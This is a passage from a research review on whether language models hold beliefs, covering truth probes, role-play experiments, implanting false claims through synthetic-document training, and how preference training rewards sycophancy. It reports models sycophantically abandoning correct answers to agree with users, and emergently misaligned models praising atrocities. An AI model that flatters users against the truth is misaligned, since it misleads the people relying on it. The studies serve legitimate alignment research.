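Vicidomini's results also suggest that probes work better on facts the model knows. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on the 45 pairs, which concerned common facts that the model could reproduce, but only 0.854 on a collection with many obscure facts. When asked to complete 200 sentences from that collection, the model gave the right ending for only 32%.

### The first probes and the word "not"

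In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that told true statements from false ones with high accuracy, and took this to show what the models believed. Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to avoid using true/false labels by relying on coherence. They searched the activations for something that behaved as truth should, giving a statement and its negation opposite verdicts.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data included statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method was also fragile. Researchers have since learned to include negations, so these failures are now mostly of historical interest, but their cause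 still matters.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in 2024 that statements leave two marks on a model's activations. In a simplified version of their idea, one mark has size a and lies along a direction u, and its sign τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The other has size b and lies along a perpendicular direction v. Its sign m can be taken to show whether the things mentioned belong together, so it is +1 for Paris and France and −1 for Paris and Australia:

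h = τ·a·u + m·b·v

If every training statement is affirmative, τ and m are always equal. A simple probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one will then point along a·u + b·v, and its score for any statement is:

score = τ·a² + m·b²

For affirmative statements the score is τ(a² + b²), so the probe gets them all right. But "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although Paris and Australia don't belong together. For negated statements m = −τ, and the score is τ(a² − b²). If b is larger than a, the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

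Poulis and colleagues found this pattern when they trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those on the middle layers did well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth, and the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more. The network seems to process a statement in stages, and an early-layer probe may detect only that two names go together. That fits with the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, where the truth direction came from comparing a subject and an attribute with the pairs the network had memorised.

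The formula applies to any rival property, because m could stand for anything that coincides with truth in the training statements. If m is +1 for statements that scientists accept, the probe learns a mixture of truth and acceptance, and when the two conflict, the one with the larger mark decides the probe's score. Negations were easy to add to the training statements, but Herrmann and Levinstein expected the other rivals to be much harder to remove.

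### How far a truth direction carries

The same study by Poulis and colleagues tested how far a probe's success on one task extends to others. Probes did well on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version got 0.57 on them. Performance declined similarly in arithmetic, where the best probe for sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

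This isn't necessarily a failure of accuracy, because we shouldn't expect a model that can't do the counting to be right. Poulis and colleagues didn't check how well the models answered these questions, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The truth direction for simple facts also depended on wording. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before each statement, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. That one may have detected something other than the model's verdict, or the model may reach a verdict differently when asked for one. People also read many sentences without deciding whether they are true.

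Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a broader test on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides;
- empirical, such as that water boils at 100°C at sea level;
- logical, about what follows from what;
- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor;
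- ethical, about behaviour that people generally recognise as right.

Probes trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of that kind and transferred well to the other four, but they almost entirely failed on two further sets.

One of these sets dealt with *sycophantic lying*, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding an invented biography in which the user claimed, for example, to have a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and said which option they favoured. They counted a switch to the user's option as a lie and compared these cases with those where the model kept its answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.55.

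The switches may not be lies. A student who gives up her answer because a mathematician disagrees may really have changed her mind. If the model had done something similar, its new answer would agree with its new verdict, and we shouldn't expect a probe for falsehood to flag it. The results don't show whether the probe missed lies or the model came to accept what the user told it.

The other set used true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies, because they go against what the user expects. The AUROC was again about 0.55. If the probes had detected literal truth regardless of the instruction, they would have ranked the cases backwards, with an AUROC near 0. If they had detected honesty as defined here, it would have been near 1. They seem to have detected neither, which suggests that the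 instruction had changed what the activations showed.

Yet a probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that one direction works for all of these kinds of truth, and that probes trained on a single kind failed to find it. When they removed such general directions from the activations, they found others that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. They therefore propose that the same model contains a spectrum of directions, from those that work for every kind of truth to those that work for a single subject.

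They could predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer by using a measure of similarity between two probes' weights, w₁ and w₂. Here Σ records how the activations vary together over the test statements:

similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / (√(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) × √(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The ordinary angle between the two directions explained 56%. A probe trained on one subject does well on another if its scores agree with those of a probe that does well there. The ordinary angle is misleading because it gives equal weight to all 8,192 dimensions, although the activations vary in fewer than 100.

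It is less clear whether the general direction satisfies uniformity. A probe trained on every set can work on all of them by adding up several special directions, even if no single state in the model works on all of them. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility.

Post-training made the gap wider. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. After post-training it was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They didn't test whether undoing the change would make a model less sycophantic, so the change could equally be a result of the sycophancy.

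### Statements on which a model has no view

People who have never heard of a town usually have no belief about which country it is in. An ordinary probe can't represent this lack of belief, because it must score every statement somewhere between true and false. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is undecided, or that the probe is poor.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore added statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model could have learned whether this was true. They tested 16 models from four families on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each subject had true, false and made-up statements, with and without "not".

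A calibration step let the standard probes abstain by returning "true" or "false" only if exactly one of those labels was plausible enough. Even so, the probes often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, answered "false" too often.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained three probes for each model, one to separate true statements from the rest, one for false statements and one for statements that were neither. Together these did better on new statements and carried over better to other subjects. The true and false directions were nearly independent rather than opposite, averaging 1.93 on a scale where 1 means that both lie on a single line and 2 that they are independent. So a model's activations may mark a statement's falsehood differently from a lack of support for it, as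 we'd expect of something that can disbelieve a statement as well as have no opinion on it.

But the third probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. "Staakess" is strange in any statement, and a spelling checker would flag it too. A harder test would use familiar words in statements that no one can settle, such as the one about the number of stars. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their made-up statements need checking against more natural examples of ignorance.

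### A model's own verdict

A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may detect the model's approval of an answer rather than its correctness, as Lu found with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked whether it believed the answer was correct, so the probes couldn't simply have been detecting the word "yes" or "no".

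The algebra is the same as for negation. Let τ be +1 for a right answer and m be +1 for an answer the model endorses. Most answers have τ = m, so a probe trained on them learns both. When Lu separated the two directions, the one for the model's own verdict transferred between mathematics and films in all four models. The one for correctness scored below chance in every case, so it tended to rank right answers below wrong ones.

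Beliefs can be false, so a state that follows the model's own verdict, even when the verdict is wrong, may resemble a belief more than one that follows the correct answer. The accuracy condition counts against such a state, so Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only to questions where they expect the model's verdict to be true. But the resemblance depends on what the verdict reflects, because a model that says "yes" when asked whether it believes an answer may only be predicting that "yes" would follow an answer of that kind.

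### Frequency, agreement and the labeller's view

The simplest alternative explanation is that probes track how often people write a claim, rather than whether it is true. A probe might give "Paris is in France" a high score because the claim appeared many times in the model's training data. Lu's study comes closest to testing this. Lu removed from each probe's score whatever the answer's length and the model's own probability for the answer could predict, and the pattern remained, so the signal wasn't just the probability the model gave its own words. But the probability of one answer in one conversation isn't the same as how common a claim is in print, and the control didn't involve common falsehoods.

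The obvious way to separate truth from popularity is to compare common falsehoods with rare truths. In Vicidomini's small model, the best single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts but only 0.638 on a mixture of ordinary facts and TruthfulQA questions. A full probe trained on the mixture reached 0.841. But these results don't isolate the effect of popularity, because the mixture also contained obscure facts and many kinds of statement.

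Agreement is harder to exclude, and in some of the data it is nearly the same thing as truth. The ethical statements of Ying and colleagues count as "true" if they describe behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical, so a probe that detected general approval would be right by definition. Probes trained on real facts also worked on fictional statements, such as that Frodo carried the ring, which nobody believes really happened. Perhaps they were detecting whether a statement agrees with the accepted source on its subject, whether that source is an atlas or *The Lord of the Rings*. The statement could also be short for "In Tolkien's story, Frodo carried the ring", which is true and which many people believe. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need statements that are true in a well-known story but false outside it, worded to make clear which is meant.

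What a probe learns also depends on where its labels come from. Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write most of their statements, then removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Their probes may therefore detect what Gemini treats as plausible rather than what is true, though this hardly matters for simple facts about triangles or boiling water. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their facts from reference databases, but they point out that a label always reflects what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for judging it. A probe trained to classify the statement as false would learn the labeller's judgement instead of the model's.

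Testing on new statements doesn't solve this problem, since the same labeller usually labels those too. A probe could presumably learn a consistent mistake in the labels, much as Krestnikov's networks learned a consistent false rule.

### The four conditions together

Passing one condition leaves room for all these rivals, so it is reasonable to test the four together. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, did this with linear probes on a model's overall activations and on single *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. Their results on the four conditions were:

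| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed later behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Good after training the probe on varied data |

The single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief if *minimal functionalism* is correct. This is roughly the view that a belief is whatever plays the right causal role.

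The result for uniformity agrees with that of Ying and colleagues, whose probe also needed varied data, and it raises the same doubt that the probe may be adding up several separate directions. The evidence on use is mixed. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that steering a model's internal representation of whether its answer is correct changes whether it retracts the answer. Ying and colleagues pushed activations along their truth directions while an 8-billion-parameter model processed 1,024 factual questions. Most of the subject-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one, by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

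So the direction that best meets the uniformity condition may not be one that the model uses. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the opposite problem with one of the standard probes. Its direction affected the models' output nearly as much as their own probe's did, but it didn't carry over well to other subjects. If no single state meets all four conditions, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the model might still track the truth subject by subject without having one belief-like representation.

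A minimal functionalist could accept Mendozza and Søgaard's conclusion, subject to those doubts about the measurements. Someone who thinks a belief must have truth as its standard would also want to know why training kept the states the probes found. To find out, researchers would have to follow those states through training.

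## Belief against pretence and supposition

Someone can enjoy a fairy tale in which the Great Wall is visible from the Moon while knowing that it isn't. If belief differs from imagining and supposing because it aims at truth, a model with beliefs should respond differently to "the Wall is visible", "the Wall is visible in this story" and "suppose the Wall were visible".

### What a fairy tale should leave alone

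A girl is listening to a tale in which a dragon carries an emperor's daughter to the Moon, where she looks down at the Great Wall every night. The girl knows that, in the story, the princess can see the Wall. If her brother asks whether astronauts on the Moon could see it too, she can tell him that they couldn't and go back to listening. The pretence affects her answers about the princess but not her beliefs about the real world, and it ends with the tale.

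Supposing works in much the same way. A physics class that supposes the Wall is visible can work out that it would have to be about 110 kilometres wide, because the eye can't easily make out anything narrower than a sixtieth of a degree. The class then drops the supposition. Let P(h) be the probability someone gives to a claim h, and P(h | q) the probability she gives to h given q. While she supposes q, she reasons with P(h | q), but P(h) stays the same. If she instead reads q in an atlas she trusts, P(h | q) becomes her new P(h), and she keeps it.

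People don't separate belief from pretence perfectly. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti point out that readers pick up some beliefs from fiction, so a slight lasting effect of a story wouldn't count against a model.

A more serious difficulty is that a system that only predicts text would also give the right answers. In ordinary text, a fairy tale about a princess who sees the Great Wall from space continues as though she can see it, and a question about astronauts after the tale usually gets a factual reply. So the answers alone can't show whether the model still represented the Wall as invisible from space while writing the tale. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, usually with probes.

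Researchers also have to decide how a probe should score a sentence from a story. Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts such statements in a third class, neither true nor false, because they are about things that don't exist. Its examples include cities from novels and games, cures for invented diseases, and words from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages invented for stories. Many of these names probably appeared in the models' training text, unlike the made-up town of Staakess, so a probe can't identify them just by their unfamiliarity.

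### How the surrounding text moves a truth direction

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether a probe's score for a sentence depends on the sentences before it. They used models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and their material included school science questions. One text begins with the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. It then gives the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, followed by an answer, which the probe scores.

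The probes responded to relevant facts, but also to irrelevant text. On Llama-2-7B, one of the best probes gave an answer an average probability of 0.50 when it stood alone, 0.92 after facts that supported it and 0.10 after facts that ruled it out. Unrelated facts moved the probability 58% as far as the relevant ones did, and strings of random characters moved it 52% as far. A similar probe trained on answers without any preceding facts did worse, and random characters shifted its probabilities about as far as the relevant facts did.

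Random characters shouldn't affect what anyone believes or supposes, so the movement they cause along a truth direction isn't a change in the model's estimate of truth. If a score moves when a model takes on a role, a researcher therefore can't assume that the model's view of the facts has changed.

The researchers also changed the supporting facts from "correct" to "incorrect". A reader who accepts what the text says should then find the answer less probable, but one who relies on her own knowledge of where New York is should ignore the change. Of two versions of a third model, OLMo-7B, the one trained to follow instructions was much more sensitive in its later layers to what the text asserted. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. A person who did the same might be too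 trusting, or might be supposing what she was told for the sake of the conversation.

In another experiment, moving a supporting fact's activations along the truth direction toward falsity in Llama-2-13B lowered the probability of the answer that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it reasons from one sentence to another. But people reason from their suppositions too, so this result doesn't distinguish belief from supposition.

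In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave two larger models false claims, for example that an encyclopedia lists New York as the capital of France. They measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from a model's activations as it reasoned about the question. Changing the prompt shifted the balance between the two answers, and strengthening one in the activations steered the model to it in 67% to 85% of cases.

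The researchers call the two representations competing beliefs because they define a belief by its role in guiding behaviour. But some of their prompts attributed the claim to the *Encyclopedia Britannica* and others to an anonymous Reddit post, which ought to affect what a reader believes. Still others told the model to treat the user's claims as absolutely authoritative, which ought to affect only what a reader says, as the quizmaster's wrong card affects the points he awards. Their definition counts both effects as changes in belief, because both change behaviour.

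### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for signs of pretence more directly. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin in 1882, for example, would have accepted that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Both sets are false, so truth can't explain a difference in how a model treats them.

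They put Llama-3.3-70B into character in four ways:

- with a prompt that described the character;
- with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never gave the name;
- by fine-tuning it on 300 answers in the character's voice;
- by *character training*, in which the model learns from a written account of the character's outlook and then from descriptions of itself in character.

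For comparison, they also produced *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to endorse harmful things on unrelated subjects.

A probe trained on 1,600 ordinary statements then scored the claims on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. To test behaviour as well, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

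| Change to Llama-3.3-70B | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row is close to what pretence predicts. The fine-tuned model presented itself as the character in 98% of its answers about its identity, but its scores for the character's false beliefs hardly moved, and it usually gave them up when challenged. It wasn't simply giving in to every challenge, because it stood by 65% of the claims that were true both then and now. It stood by only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

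Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a classifier could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, the claims a character would accept from those it would reject. The direction it used was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. So the activations carry separate information about what Darwin would say and about what is true, much as the girl can keep track of both the princess and the astronauts.

But on the probe's original scale, role-play did raise the scores of falsehoods a character would accept relative to those it would reject. This held for all fifteen characters, whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. The challenge test isn't a clean test of pretence either. An actor playing Darwin would defend the aether against any number of experts, as the part requires, whereas the model often took the claim back while still speaking in Darwin's voice.

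Character training went further. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, and it usually defended its character's errors. The 0.12 in the table may not be directly comparable with the other two rows, because the paper elsewhere gives the same figure for the gap between the accepted and the rejected falsehoods, which isn't quite what those rows measure. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment averages only the two kinds of statement that moved most, denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, while the percentages in that row cover all thirteen kinds.

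Sturgeon and colleagues think that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. Much of their evidence for this change comes from statements such as praise for Hitler, where "true" and "morally acceptable" are hard to separate, so the probe might have detected a change in what the model approves of.

### A character that never leaves the stage

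Murray Shanahan thinks there is nothing special about the Darwin case. With Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he argued in 2023 that a dialogue system is best understood as playing a role. On this account the helpful assistant is one more character, and when it writes "I believe", the words belong to the character as Hamlet's lines belong to Hamlet. In one of their examples, the system claims to have thought of an object and the user has to guess it. If the user asks for the final answer again, the system may name a different object that fits its earlier replies equally well, which suggests that it never had one in mind. Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic later proposed an explanation of how a model could come to play roles. To predict text, it has to take on the part of whoever wrote it, so it learns to pick the character that best fits each context.

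*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that comparisons with role-play usually presuppose someone who plays the role. Hamlet doesn't believe anything, but the actor playing him believes that he is on a stage and that the sword is blunt. If the network is the player, it presumably has states of its own about which character it is playing and what is true, and those could be beliefs. If there is no player, then "role-play" only means producing text that suits a character, and it no longer contrasts with sincere belief. A defender of Shanahan could accept this and reply that the comparison was only meant to describe behaviour, just as we can describe what a character in a novel believes without supposing that the book itself has beliefs.

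The paper also argues that users probably can't keep treating a chatbot's beliefs as they treat a film character's, because companies design chatbots to seem human. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

The other difficulty for the role-play account is that we recognise pretence by what happens outside it. The quizmaster awards points for "yes", but he wouldn't bet his savings on it. Suppose a chatbot's assistant character denies in every conversation that the Wall is visible, relies on the denial when it writes a quiz or plans a museum display, and defends it under pressure. If the model never drops the denial in any other setting, it is hard to say what makes the denial a performance. An interpretationist would call it a belief. Someone who accepts the truth norm would care less about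 the label than about whether the state behind the denial has the function of being true.

The experiment with Darwin partly addresses this. The model's ordinary estimate of truth mostly persisted when it took on a historical character lightly, so there is something behind those characters. But that estimate could belong to the assistant, which on Shanahan's account is also a character. In that case, one character's view of the facts would persist while the model plays others, which looks a good deal like having a view.

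### Falsehoods from invented documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe false claims rather than merely state them. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim was true, for instance that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. A language model then produced about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news stories, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict the text, as in pretraining. The model usually began to adopt the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

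They call what they measured *belief depth*, and they tested it in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim without being asked about it? They had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive scrutiny? They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also had another model argue against the claim for four rounds.
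- **Internal representation.** Do the model's activations mark the claim as true? They used an ordinary truth probe, and then a stricter one trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from genuine and planted truths.

They planted 24 false claims, one at a time except in the strict probe test, which used a smaller model with many claims planted at once. The results depended heavily on how plausible a claim was:

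| Kind of claim | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held; the strict probe couldn't pick out any of them |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Held; the strict probe missed three of five |
| Technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but the strict probe picked them out |
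| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often broke down under scrutiny, and the strict probe picked them out |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model already found many of those claims plausible. In the most revealing case, the trained model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with it. Like the mother who keeps finding new explanations for the missing money, the model seems to have had both views available and used whichever one the situation prompted.

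Extra thinking didn't help much. The researchers planted six falsehoods in Qwen-3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake claim, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

### The same falsehood, planted or played

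Slocum and colleagues also put the same false claims into prompts, using the most convincing of twenty prompts for each claim, so we can compare the two methods on the same tests:

| Test | Prompt that asserts the claim | Training on invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and estimates that depend on the claim | Uses it | Uses it |
| Instruction to answer by its real beliefs | Gives it up much more often | Gives it up slightly more often |
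| Four rounds of argument | Often abandons it | Mostly keeps it |
| Ordinary truth probe | Scores it as true | Scores it as true |
| Strict probe | Picks it out as false | Misses the most plausible claims |

The entries leave out the obvious falsehoods, on which both methods did worse. Someone who saw only the oven code couldn't tell the two models apart. The ordinary probe couldn't either, which fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that earlier sentences change such probes' outputs. The models differed when someone challenged them or told them to set aside what they had been taught, which is when we would expect pretence to end.

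The clearest comparison with role-play came from telling models to pretend. When researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it answered direct questions as though it were, but did badly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They trained another model on conversations that each began with a list of the false claims and an instruction to act as though they were true. When they removed that instruction, the model answered truthfully again, even about the plausible claims, so it had learned to pretend only when told to.

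Role-played beliefs in the Darwin experiment were similarly fragile, since the model stood by only 14% of them. But the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the model with one short reply, whereas Slocum and colleagues used four rounds of argument.

Warnings worked much less well than the instruction to pretend. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every invented document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were unreliable, but after training on them it took up all but the obvious falsehoods about as firmly as it did without the notice. Most people who had read such a notice 40,000 times would not go on to recommend baking at 450°F, so in this respect the model's states were much less sensitive to evidence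 than human beliefs usually are. The training rewarded only prediction, and the notice didn't change which words came next in the documents.

### Deceived, or just trained

A state that researchers install with forged documents can still be a belief, since people often get false beliefs from testimony. A schoolchild who reads in her textbook that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon believes it, and she would believe it just as much if someone had forged the book to trick her. The model also resists some false claims more than others, as people do. Most people are easier to deceive about a golfer's career than about gravity, and the probability the model had earlier given a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold (r² was close to 0.6 on most tests).

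The strict probe's success with the less plausible claims doesn't prove that the model treated them as suppositions rather than beliefs. Some of the internal features the probe relied on respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented those claims a little like suppositions. But the invented documents also used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

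On the teleosemantic theories, whether a stored claim aims at truth depends on the function of the mechanism that stored it. Training kept the cake claim because it fitted the invented documents, not because it was true. The child's belief about the Wall wasn't kept for being true either, but it still has the function of being true, which it gets from her general ability to learn about the world from books. If pretraining gave the network a mechanism for recording how things are, then the model that recommends 450°F has made a mistake, as the child has. If the mechanism's function is only to record what documents contain, it worked correctly.

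## What post-training rewards

The model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F learned to do so because training rewarded it for matching invented documents. Post-training rewards models for other things, such as pleasing a rater or passing a test, so it could give their internal states a job that pretraining didn't. Whether that job is to be true depends on what earns the reward, and in every common method a false answer can sometimes earn it:

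| Kind of training | What earns reward | How a false answer can earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) | Matching the example | The example is wrong |
| Ratings | A rater's approval, or a program's prediction of it | The rater shares the mistake, or likes agreement |
| Answer keys | Matching the stored answer | The key is wrong |
| Automatic checks | Passing the tests | The tests miss the error |
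| Written principles | A judge's verdict, often another model's, that the answer fits them | The error sounds honest, and the judge doesn't notice it |

### Raters who share a mistake

Suppose raters hold a false view on 20 of every 100 questions and give one point to each answer that agrees with them. A chatbot that always told the truth would average 0.8 points per question, and one that copied the raters would average 1.0. The truthful chatbot loses reward only where the raters are wrong, so training pushes it away from the truth on those questions.

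Hiring more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong on about 6% of questions. But if they all share the same misconceptions, as doctors in 1982 did about ulcers, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

Real raters usually compare two answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one they will prefer. The usual formula gives each answer a score r:

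P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it, the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that favours high scores. It makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training.

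If agreeing with the user's mistake scores one point more than correcting it, a model that used to agree 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time when β = 1 and 90% when β = 3. A model that used to agree 1% of the time will agree about 3% of the time when β = 1 and 17% when β = 3. So biased feedback raises agreement by the most percentage points where the model was already unsure.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake, as in the 20% example. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the user also rates the answers.

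Even so, agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. For example, if there are ten equally likely corrections, an agreeing answer might beat each of nine dull ones 60% of the time but lose 99% of the time to the tenth, which explains the mistake well. The tenth scores high enough to raise the corrections' average above the agreeing answer's score (0.5 against 0.41, if the dull ones score 0), so gentle training would make the model agree less.

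### Where sycophancy comes from

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to side with its user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five chatbots they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, to see whether human feedback was responsible for models' sycophancy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, though, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

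They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less often for harder misconceptions.

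Shapira and colleagues found the same bias in publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggests a wrong answer, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

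In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In an account cited by Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a rater who says only which of two answers is better can't convey whether she preferred it because it was good or because it agreed with the user. This is true of a single comparison, but the conclusion is too strong. The people in Sharma and colleagues' data also rewarded truthfulness, and the public reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

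It also isn't clear that ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, using rebuttals of correct answers, users' opinions, and personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers far outnumbered the preference data, and in two of the three model families they activated the models' internal signal for sycophancy about as strongly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers who choose the examples may bear more responsibility than the raters. Results might differ at companies with different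 raters and larger models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that earlier studies disagreed partly because the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. They gave 13 versions of models from five families multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the model's lead, which is how far its own answer was ahead of B on a logarithmic scale, and the push, which is how much the claim reduced that lead. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

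For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2 has a lead of ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1, so a push of 1.5 makes it switch. A second model that gives its own answer 0.95 and B 0.01 has a lead of 4.6, so a push of 3 doesn't make it switch. Counting only switches would make the second model look more independent, although the claim moved it twice as far.

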